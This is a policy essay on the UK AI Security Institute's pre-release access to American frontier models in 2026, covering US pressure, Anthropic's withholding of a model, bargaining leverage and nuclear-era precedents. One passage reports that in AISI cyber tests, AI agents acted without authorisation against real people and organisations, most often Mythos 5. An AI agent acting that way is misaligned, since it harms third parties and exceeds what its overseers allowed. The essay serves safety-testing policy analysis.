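Testers get access that ordinary customers cannot buy. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they work with some of a model's safety filters deliberately switched off, to learn how it could help someone planning a cyberattack. In April 2026 they gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web.

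AISI also studies how models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, has sections on AISI's evaluations of alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and monitorability (how well people can follow what it is doing).

The value of all this depends on when the testers get the model. SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological risks, gives unusually exact dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received the model on 26 October, 22 days before release, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. An early version, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. If SecureBio had started work on release day, it could have reported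 the same fault, but OpenAI would have been correcting a model that customers already had.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing on 1 September and put Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards, on general sale. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

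AISI could presumably still have learnt something about Mythos 5.1 by buying access to Fable 5.1, as anyone could. The two were again the same model underneath, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes of each such pair in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But AISI would have been testing Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and so could have learnt much less about what the underlying model was capable of.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said American testers came first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new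 frontier model.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. These statements establish that Washington made the request and that AISI did not get the model. Neither company would comment, and it is unclear when officials first made the request.

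Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing their latest models, and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. That is stronger than the evidence supports. Politico described a request, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story. Officials would have had to make the request by 1 September to influence the launch.

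A request to let American testers go first also need not exclude British ones. AISI could have tested each model after the Americans had finished and before it went on sale, but only if the company's timetable allowed it. President Trump's June executive order allows officials up to 30 days with a new model, and a developer that released its model as soon as they had finished would leave AISI no time.

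### Why Anthropic held the model back

US pressure is the most natural explanation. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. After the June export order, the company had good reason not to send a new model abroad without US officials' agreement. If the senior official was right that the policy applied to every new frontier model, it already applied on 1 September.

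But the policy should then have applied to GPT-6 Astra too, which AISI tested before its release. American officials may have finished with that model early enough to leave AISI some time, or OpenAI may have been more willing to share. The official may also have made the policy sound more consistent than it was.

The two models also differed in ways that could have mattered to both Anthropic and the White House. OpenAI was about to put GPT-6 Astra on general sale, so AISI got it only a little earlier than other foreigners would. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and went only to selected American organisations. Sharing it with AISI would have given it to a foreign government while Washington was still considering which foreign partners could have it.

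This explanation also doesn't account for July, when AISI tested Mythos 5, another restricted model, with its cyber safeguards disabled, weeks before the EU's cybersecurity agency was confirmed as a user. Anthropic or the White House must have become more cautious over the following month, unless AISI had received Mythos 5 under an earlier arrangement.

In between, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Testers had run several models on a cyber security challenge 122 times, with access to the open internet, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten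 runs, out of 43 it attempted.

A cautious developer might well have wanted changes at AISI before handing over a more capable model, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) points out that Anthropic neither explained its decision nor linked it to these findings. An OpenAI agent had also misbehaved in AISI's tests, and OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

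Pressure from Washington probably explains most of what happened, and the kind of model probably affected how strongly officials felt about it. Anthropic still had some choice, because it set the release date and could have waited until American officials agreed to let AISI in. Waiting would have delayed the release and perhaps lost Anthropic some goodwill in Washington, and it had no duty to keep the arrangement with AISI.

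### Three readings and a careful government

Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, called the news "just the start of what is to come" and said any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of testing institutes that needs early access to American models can therefore look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

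Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". He said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If so, leaving AISI out also hurts Americans, because the center testing in its place has fewer resources to find the same faults. McBride worries about how far Britain can rely on AISI and Brundage about the quality of the testing, and both could be right.

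Ed Newton-Rex blamed the voluntary arrangement and used the episode to argue for mandatory testing. Such a law in Britain would have given AISI a claim on Anthropic, but the company might have contested it because it was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. It could also have contested a claim in the EU.

The British government was much milder in public. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. The spokesperson added that no country could tackle AI's risks alone. Unnamed officials had told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a related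 fear that Washington alone would come to review frontier models.

The mild tone is understandable, since AISI needed Anthropic's next model and had neither a contract nor a promise in the memorandum to invoke. Ministers could only have accused the company of letting down a partner, and they evidently thought it wiser not to.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took a different position while the request was still in force, saying that the risks had grown and that testing was not enough (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). This was sensible advice whatever happened to AISI, but it also prepared the public for a time when Britain might have fewer models to test.

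### What restored access

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped its request. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to achieve this. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Telegraph attributed this outcome to lobbying by Narayan, while Narayan credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together.

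Both accounts favour the British side, and the White House has not given its own. American policy was also changing for other reasons. On 9 October the president's new AI task force told developers they must report security incidents involving their models. A Reuters report in The Straits Times described the reversal as part of a softer American approach to international work on safety. British lobbying may have succeeded mainly because of its timing.

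Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the request and the report of its reversal. AISI's difficulty with Anthropic lasted longer. The Telegraph's story came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, and once Anthropic released a successor in November, it hardly mattered whether AISI had ever received the older model.

Seventeen days is nonetheless surprisingly short. The June export order lasted a day longer, even though American customers had lost access too. The September request inconvenienced almost nobody in the United States, so it could easily have continued for months. That it didn't is some evidence that an ally's diplomacy can work without pressure from American customers. Restoring a testing body's access is a much smaller request than exempting a whole country from an export ban, which Washington had reportedly refused to do in June.

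The accounts of the reversal describe lobbying and a summit but no written terms. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked how long that would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He used the same speech to announce a task force to defend government systems, after trial projects with frontier models found over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. That work also needs access to good models, and Washington could interrupt it in the same way.

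According to Butcher, Narayan also planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The amendments would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. These duties would fall on British infrastructure companies, so AISI would still depend on the developers' goodwill.

### The November releases

AISI's access to new models from September to November looks like this:

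| Model | Release | Did AISI test it first? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Financial Times report; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office statement; OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Press reports that the White House request covered them |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Almost certainly | AISI section in Anthropic's system card |
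| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Unclear | AISI published results on 1 December |

It is unclear whether the request covered the three models released on 22 September, because Politico's report came two days after their release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interprets the request as covering them and says Anthropic had declined to submit two models in a month, the second being Opus 5.5. Neither company had confirmed this.

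There is better evidence that AISI tested Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's system card two days after the release, and his contents list includes a section called "UK AISI Testing" in the chapter on alignment. Developers normally publish a system card with the model, so AISI must have done this work before the release. AISI therefore regained access to Anthropic's most restricted line of models within a month of Washington's change of mind. Anthropic's memorandum had not changed in the meantime, which is perhaps the best reason to think that Washington's attitude was decisive in September.

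OpenAI must have cooperated with AISI over GPT-6.2 Astra, because the institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not have done. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and planted no way in, so the model had to find a real weakness. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model broke in on all twelve attempts. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

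AISI published these results two weeks after the release, and its abstract gives no date for the tests. SecureBio had received the model three weeks before launch, so OpenAI was willing to admit outside testers by then. It would be odd if OpenAI had left AISI out, but the published dates don't show whether it did. If AISI started only after the release, British organisations had less time to prepare than they might have had.

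### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Early access to a model doesn't give a government everything its developer learns from it. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. In their view, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

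The US government briefed Britain's NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies may also have spoken to the British government, but the briefing on record came from the US government.

The deals do not ensure that the companies keep Britain informed. Neither company's memorandum with Britain specifies which discoveries the company must report, which British body it should tell, or by when. Both companies could therefore report a discovery to Washington first without breaching their memorandums.

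They may also have been right to do so. A weakness in widely used cryptography is dangerous to know about, and each additional government that learns of it could leak it. The US government also had much to protect. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. But British operators had the same interest in an early warning, and they depended on American officials to decide when the British government should know.

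A more useful clause would name the NCSC as the recipient and cover any discovery that threatens widely used software or cryptography. It would require the company to tell the NCSC within a day of telling its own government, unless the law forbids it. The exception is necessary because no company would promise to break American law, and officials could still prevent disclosure by classifying the finding or issuing an order. But an informal request would not trigger the exception. Officials who wanted the company to keep quiet would have to use a legal power, and the British government would then know whom to complain to. The same wording in a testing clause would have helped AISI in September, when Anthropic had no promise to Britain to weigh against whatever officials were asking of it.

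Developers might refuse to sign such a clause because it would put them between two governments. They could also ignore it if they signed it only in a non-binding memorandum. Still, developers do not always do what officials ask. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

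## What can a junior partner offer or withhold, and do companies defend it?

A British negotiator who wants early warnings or guaranteed supply from a company has to offer something in return. Junior partners have several things that AI companies want, but the companies can get most of them elsewhere, and the partners' governments often don't control them. The companies object when Washington restricts their products, but in 2026 they complied each time, and there is little sign that they took risks specifically for foreign partners.

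### What companies want from smaller states

| What the country has | Who controls it | How fast the country could withhold it | What the company could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and data-centre sites | Grid companies, planners and private owners, under government rules | New connections at once; a working site perhaps in months, if the owner goes to court | Sites in other countries, if it can wait for them |
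| Customers | Mostly private firms; ministers control only public purchasing | Years in most cases, as contracts end | Other buyers, while computing capacity is scarce |
| Chip-making inputs | A few private firms, under state export controls | Days | Nothing for the most advanced machines; new suppliers of chemicals within a few years |
| Research staff | The staff themselves | Hardly at all | Offices elsewhere, for people willing to move |
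| Trusted testing | The government | At once | American and private testers |
| Favourable regulation | Ministers and parliament | Months or years if it takes a new law | Training and launching models elsewhere |

Leicht builds his proposal on electricity because it is worth most while developers are short of computing capacity. Norway or Canada could offer a lot, but Britain can't offer much soon. A country that threatens to cut power to a working data centre also risks harming itself, because local hospitals and banks may be running their own systems in the same building.

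Governments can't quickly move customers away from foreign suppliers, which weakens the leverage that a market as large as Europe's seems to offer. According to Nolan, more than four-fifths of the EU's technology and 70% of its cloud computing come from outside the bloc. Some public bodies have begun to leave American suppliers. The European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine, and Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved Microsoft off public-sector infrastructure. But under the cloud law that the European Commission proposed in June 2026, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and American companies could still compete for the rest.

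But foreign customers have changed American policy before. Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that the White House's discussions were entirely about national security, and that he pressed it to consider the damage to American companies abroad. The administration eventually declassified much about its surveillance, and in 2014 it added safeguards for foreigners. That took months, and much of the distrust remained. Kerry sees the June cut-off as a similar blow, and counts some 46 countries now putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own.

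A customer's threat to leave is more credible if the customer has an alternative. Axios points out that Chinese models can provide one without beating OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so long as they are useful and available. A Chilean retailer might switch to a Chinese model, but a British ministry could hardly move its most sensitive work to one.

Chip-making inputs are the most powerful item on the list. ASML's machines have no equal, and the Dutch government can stop exports by refusing a licence. Export controls can also take effect quickly. In July 2019, Japan announced tighter controls on exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea and applied them three days later. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, describes how South Korea then built up its own suppliers to reduce its dependence on Japan. A state that uses this power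 can therefore lose it, at least where rivals can learn to make the product.

Chip controls are also poorly suited to a dispute with an AI developer, because the shortage would hit chip manufacturers first. ASML also needs American components, so Washington could retaliate quickly. Britain's nearest equivalent is Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are used in many data centres. But Arm is majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank and has already licensed many of its designs, so British ministers would find it hard to use as a threat.

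Ministers have even less control over researchers. DeepMind's staff are a good reason for Google to stay in London, but the British government can't order them to stop working for an American company. It can attract researchers through visas, universities and research funding, but that takes years. If Google moved the work to California, some of the staff would go too.

AISI, by contrast, belongs to the government, which could stop testing a company's models at any time. The company would lose a free, expert search for faults and some credibility with other governments. But Britain would lose its best way to find out what new models can do, so a threat to stop testing isn't very convincing. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without British tests also showed that a developer could manage a major launch without them.

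Favourable regulation costs little money, and OpenAI's complaint about copyright suggests that developers value it. But a government usually has to legislate for everyone, which weakens regulation as a bargaining chip. If Parliament let developers train on copyrighted works in exchange for OpenAI's promise of access, Google and Anthropic would get the same benefit without promising anything. A minister could offer a particular company faster planning decisions, but would still need to treat its rivals fairly.

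Leicht mentions a cheaper offer that almost any country could make, a clear list of what it needs. Developers have too few staff to work out each country's needs, so a government that brings such a list saves them work and looks like a long-term customer. It could also assemble a group of buyers with similar needs. This should improve the terms of a sale, but it would not make a developer defy Washington.

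### Belgium's uranium in 1944

Belgium, a small state, had a much better bargaining position in 1944. The Belgian company Union Minière du Haut Katanga owned the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, which had the richest uranium ore then known. Edgar Sengier, who ran the company, sent about 1,200 tons of ore to a warehouse in New York in 1940. He sold it to the US Army two years later. The Americans and British then wanted the ore still underground, to use it and to keep it from anyone else.

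The two great powers needed Union Minière to reopen its flooded mine and the Belgian government to commit the Congo's future exports, so they negotiated with both. Britain led much of the negotiation, and British investors owned a large minority of Union Minière's shares, which gave London some influence inside the company. Britain is in a similar position with AI now, because it needs consent from both a private company and that company's home state.

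Belgium, Britain and the United States reached an agreement on 26 September 1944, a few weeks after the liberation of Brussels. Belgium promised to keep the Congo's uranium under the three governments' control and gave Britain and the United States first refusal on it for ten years. Union Minière's sales company got a contract to supply ore containing 1,720 tons of uranium oxide, and the Allies helped Union Minière reopen the mine. The Congolese miners who dug the ore had no say in the agreement or the contract.

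Belgium also secured a promise that if the American and British governments decided to use the ore as a commercial source of energy, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". In return, Belgium agreed not to use the ore for energy itself without consulting them and getting their agreement. These terms were better than those Churchill had accepted at Quebec a year earlier, when he left Britain's share of the commercial benefits to the President's judgement.

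The promise was slow to produce anything. Nobody could yet generate commercial power from uranium in 1944, and after 1946 the McMahon Act stopped American officials from sharing most of what they knew. By then the ore was leaving the Congo. Belgian ministers pressed for years for what they thought they had been promised. In 1951 the buyers agreed to pay an extra charge on the ore, which helped finance Belgian nuclear research, and in 1955 the United States signed a civil nuclear agreement with Belgium. An American-designed reactor started up at Mol, in northern Belgium, in 1962. Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986) is a detailed history of the diplomacy.

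Belgium got money at once and technology more than a decade later. It could have demanded more by stopping uranium shipments, but that would have meant defying the two allies on whom its security depended. Its position also weakened as the United States found uranium at home and bought it from Canada and South Africa.

No junior partner today, except possibly the Netherlands, can offer an AI developer anything as scarce as Shinkolobwe's ore. But a country with spare electricity has one advantage over Belgium, which couldn't withhold ore it had already shipped. A data centre needs power every hour, so the host doesn't have to deliver everything before the company delivers anything.

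### Does a data centre tie the company down?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which a host country can gain power over a foreign company after it invests. A mining company that hasn't yet invested can choose among countries, so the host offers low taxes and other favours to attract it. Once the company has put its money into a mine, it can't move the mine. The risk that the project would fail has also passed, and local people learn how to run it. The host can then raise taxes, demand a share of the company or nationalise it.

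Vernon's argument suits copper and oil, and it partly applies to data centres. A building, a grid connection and a cooling system are hard to move, and a developer short of capacity would suffer if it lost them. To the extent that the argument applies, a country could accept weak promises at first and demand better ones after construction.

One difficulty is that the AI company may not have sunk much of its own money. At Stargate UK and Loughton, OpenAI and Microsoft were only prospective tenants. In projects like these, a local builder and its lenders carry much of the fixed cost and are tied to the project, while the American company can leave when its lease allows.

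The host also can't take over the most valuable part of the system. A government that seized a copper mine could go on selling copper, but if Britain seized a data centre running an OpenAI model, it would get buildings and chips. OpenAI could stop sending new versions of the model and would presumably have protected the weights of the old one. Leicht notes that even the data centres OpenAI sells as "sovereign" need maintenance and a continued supply of models, and that "if you buy a datacenter, you're largely stuck with it." So the fixed investment can strengthen the supplier's position instead of the host's.

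New technology keeps restoring the company's advantage. Chips fall behind within a few years, and the host would need the company's help, and probably an American licence, to replace them with the latest ones. When Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on foreign-owned manufacturing in developing countries in 1987, he found that companies did not typically lose bargaining power steadily, as they had in mining, and that changing technology helped to protect them. AI services also keep changing, so they are much more like manufacturing than mining.

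Meanwhile, the host's businesses rebuild their work around the model. After two years they may find it harder to leave than the developer does.

The host could still run openly downloadable models on the seized machines during a cut-off. That is a reason to want data centres at home, even if they don't secure the best American model. A government that hoped to use them as leverage would do better to have them built in stages, approving each extension of the site or additional block of electricity only after the company had delivered the models it promised. The company would then still want something from the host, which Vernon described as its position before it invests.

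### What the companies said in public

Leicht hopes a company with a stake in the host country will defend that country in Washington. The restrictions of June and September 2026 are the best test so far, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had signed the kind of deal he proposes.

Anthropic objected on the evening it received the export order. In its 12 June statement, the company disputed the evidence and argued that recalling a product on such grounds would stop almost all new releases. It apologised to its customers but didn't argue that allied governments or foreign companies had a right to be served. It also said the US government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Anthropic would apparently have accepted in principle a cut-off that followed such a process, however much it hurt British customers.

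OpenAI mentioned foreigners more directly when it limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later. It wrote that the government's process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from several groups, including "global partners who need them", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reports that Altman told staff in a memo that officials would approve customers one at a time during the preview, and that OpenAI had told the officials it did not want this arrangement long term.

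The companies were much quieter in September, when neither would comment to reporters on the White House's request about British testing, as Stan noted.

On 9 September, after news had broken that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, spoke at a security conference in the United States. She said the company's goal was for the American government and the "five eye community" to have the use of all its tools. She meant the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was with her at the event, according to FedScoop. Her statement was friendly, but it described a future goal and put no pressure on Washington over the model British testers lacked.

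### What they lobbied for

Anthropic lobbied hard in June, at least for itself. Fortune (2026) reported that it sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order to argue against the order. Foreign customers benefited from this lobbying, since they regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as Americans. Their interests matched Anthropic's because the company had lost all its sales of the model.

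At the G7 summit, the companies had a chance to speak for foreign customers in front of President Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. At the leaders' lunch on 17 June, Amodei named "structured access" to frontier models as an area for international cooperation, along with trade in chips that excluded China. He and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead a coalition to shape AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. This is probably the clearest known case of a developer's chief executive asking for allied access while an American ban was in force. Structured access could still let Washington decide who received what, and the lunch produced no binding commitments.

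Altman met separately with many of the leaders, who repeatedly told him they wanted dependable partners. At the lunch, he said he appreciated the sovereignty of the democracies present, but that OpenAI was an American company and would "be governed by the laws of the United States". Axios' *New global order* (2026) quotes these remarks and reports that Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". That was also in the companies' interest, since a Europe that built its own models would buy fewer of theirs.

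Altman went further in a July article for the Financial Times. He proposed a US-led international body that would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage to make them comply, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Since OpenAI's chief executive has proposed making access conditional, a junior partner may not be able to rely on the company to protect its access. The conditions might be reasonable safety requirements, but a country that failed to meet them could lose access to the models with the developer's approval.

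There is no public sign that either company campaigned for AISI in September. The accounts of Washington's change of mind credit British ministers and the King's summit, and none credits the developers. But companies do much of their lobbying in private, and Anthropic had good reasons not to embarrass officials whose cooperation it needed, so it may have done more for Britain than anyone outside the talks knows.

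### What they did when told to stop

Both companies complied. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed it to serve a list of American institutions, and it did so without waiting for its foreign partners. Anthropic was still discussing the partners' access with officials on 30 June.

This was a sensible commercial decision, and restoring some customers first may have been the quickest way to restore the rest. Waiting for the foreign partners would also have left American hospitals and banks without a tool for their defence. But the decision shows how quickly the interests of a company and its foreign partners can diverge. Their interests are the same while nobody can buy the model, but once Washington lets the company serve Americans, it gets much of its business back and has less reason to keep fighting for its foreign partners.

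Anthropic was willing to fight the administration in court over the Pentagon's measures, which threatened the company itself. The known lawsuit over the export order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, although Anthropic's talks succeeded before its own lawsuit could have achieved much. Neither company publicly refused an official's request in order to serve an ally, or delayed an American launch until foreign partners could join it.

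A compute-for-access deal might change this by giving the company something to lose abroad. The host would have to make sure the loss continued after the company regained its American customers. Otherwise the company would have the same reason to settle for a partial release that Anthropic had on 26 June.

### How the two permissions combine

A rough calculation with invented numbers helps to compare what a country might secure with its leverage. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer will be willing to supply Britain without interruption over the next year, and a 70% chance that the US government will permit it throughout. Britain needs both, so if the two are independent, its chance of unbroken access is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%.

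| Arrangement | Developer willing | Washington permits | Chance of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American supplier, no deal | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| With a company deal | 98% | 70% | 69% |
| With a US guarantee | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| With both | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| Two American suppliers, all decisions independent | 90% each | 70% each | 86% |
| Two American suppliers, one decision in Washington | 90% each | 70% for both together | 69% |

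The company deal helps least because it improves the figure that was already high. Even a perfect contract could not lift the result above 70%, the chance of permission, unless it also changed what Washington did. Leicht thinks it would, because the company would lobby. To match the US guarantee in the table, the company would have to raise the chance of permission from 70% to about 83% (0.98 × 0.83 ≈ 0.81). The companies' actions in 2026 don't show that they can do this for a foreign partner, but don't rule it out either.

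The guarantee is better than the company deal only if Washington is less reliable than the developers and a promise would make it more reliable. If American officials broke such promises as readily as they made them, the guarantee would add nothing. If developers were so short of capacity that they had only a 60% chance of serving Britain, and Washington had a 95% chance of permitting it, the company deal would be better.

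The two decisions may not be independent either. A developer that wants to please Washington may become unwilling to supply Britain just when US officials disapprove. That would raise the chance of access slightly above 63%, because the two refusals would coincide more often. If the developer refused only when Washington also refused, the chance would be the full 70%. If the two never refused at the same time, it would be 60%. For a single supplier, the connection therefore matters less than one might expect.

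Whether the decisions are independent matters far more with two suppliers. If they are all independent, each supplier has a 37% chance of failing and both fail only about 14% of the time, so Britain has an 86% chance of having at least one. But if Washington makes one decision for every American developer, the second supplier protects Britain only from the first company's own refusal. The chance of access is then 0.7 × 0.99, or 69%, about the same as with one supplier and a good contract.

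The risks of losing access to each supplier are probably partly linked. Washington's June order named only Anthropic's models, so British customers could still use OpenAI's existing ones. Two weeks later officials were approving customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, and in September they made the same request of both companies. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a general American restriction, and otherwise an 18% chance that officials restrict each developer separately. Each supplier still has about a 70% chance of permission, but having two gives Britain a 79% chance of access to at least one.

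A supplier outside American control does more for continuity. If Britain had a fallback that was 90% likely to be available whatever Washington and the American developer did, the chance of having neither the fallback nor the American model would be 0.37 × 0.1, or about 4%. Britain would then be about 96% likely to have a working model whenever it needed one, although its chance of unbroken access to the best American model would still be 63%. The fallback might be a model from Mistral or one that the government had already downloaded. If it needed new American chips every year, it would be less independent than these figures assume.

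The gap widens over a longer contract. If the odds were the same each year and the years were independent, Britain would have a 25% chance of three unbroken years with its American supplier. That figure counts an eighteen-day interruption as a failure, just like a permanent ban, so it overstates the danger for a business that could cope with three weeks on an older model. It is a better measure for a hospital or a cyber defence team that could not.

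## Did agreements between governments hold better?

Only some did. The US government had dropped most of its wartime nuclear promises to Britain by January 1948, less than five years after Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. The promises it made in 1958 are still in force, largely because Congress had authorised them, whereas it did not know about the wartime ones. The two governments also signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, but a trade dispute stalled it within three months.

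### A secret agreement and a lost memorandum

The Quebec Agreement mostly worked while the war lasted. British scientists joined the American project, and Britain gave its consent before the bombing of Japan. The agreement also restrained Britain. British officials had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French reactor patents. When the Americans found out in 1944, they objected that this violated the agreement's rule on third parties, and Britain broke its promise to France.

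It was less clear what would happen in peacetime. Roosevelt and Churchill discussed this at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944, and initialled a short record. Under it, "full collaboration" on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes was to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper the United States could no longer end the partnership alone.

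Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find his copy, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for theirs. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* enclosed a photograph of it, taken by a special section of the Air Ministry and flown out by a trusted officer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, still doubted that the document was genuine. Years later the American copy turned up among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently seen the code name "Tube Alloys" and filed it as a paper about naval guns or boiler tubes.

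Congress did not know about either document. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* of leaders who "made secret agreements that remained just that".

President Truman, Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King tried again in November 1945, when they signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it meant. Arneson recounts that Britain decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated much more readily over uranium, which they needed, than over information that Britain needed.

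American officials worried that Britain and its plutonium plants would be badly exposed in another war. They also raised a legal problem. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires member states to register their treaties, which the UN then publishes, so a new agreement might have become public during UN talks on the international control of atomic energy. Roosevelt could give these promises more easily because they were secret, but their secrecy made it harder for Truman to renew them.

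### Why a president's promise gave way to a statute

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 ended the argument by prohibiting most of what Britain was asking for. Congress wrote the act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised.

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate (Congressional Research Service, 2015). A president can also make executive agreements, with or without authority from Congress. Many agreements of both kinds need further legislation before American courts can apply them.

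Roosevelt had made his promises without Congress. When a later statute conflicts with such a promise, American officials must obey the statute. The other country can accuse the United States of breaking its word, but that does not protect an official who hands over a reactor design. Baylis notes that the Act made nuclear collaboration illegal "on pain of imprisonment or even death".

If the Senate had approved the partnership in 1944, Congress would have known what it was about to break in 1946, and senators who had voted for the partnership might have exempted Britain. Approval would not have solved the problem completely, because a later statute overrides even an approved treaty within the United States.

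If Congress had known about the Quebec Agreement at the start, it might have rejected the partnership. The congressional committee on atomic energy first heard about the agreement in May 1947. Two leading members, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were very disturbed that the United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and they pressed the administration to remove the clause. Britain may have obtained its veto only because Congress did not know about it.

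### What Britain gave up in 1948

By then Britain had uranium to bargain with. The two governments had divided new ore equally since July 1946. Britain had built up a stock of about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use, while American plants were running short.

Some members of Congress wanted to make Marshall aid, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, conditional on uranium. Robert Lovett, the acting Secretary of State, opposed this. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he argued that no British government would surrender such an asset for a sum that would do little to ease its financial crisis. The officials agreed to keep the two subjects apart. They also had little information to offer in exchange. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that the 1946 Act severely restricted what they could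 share.

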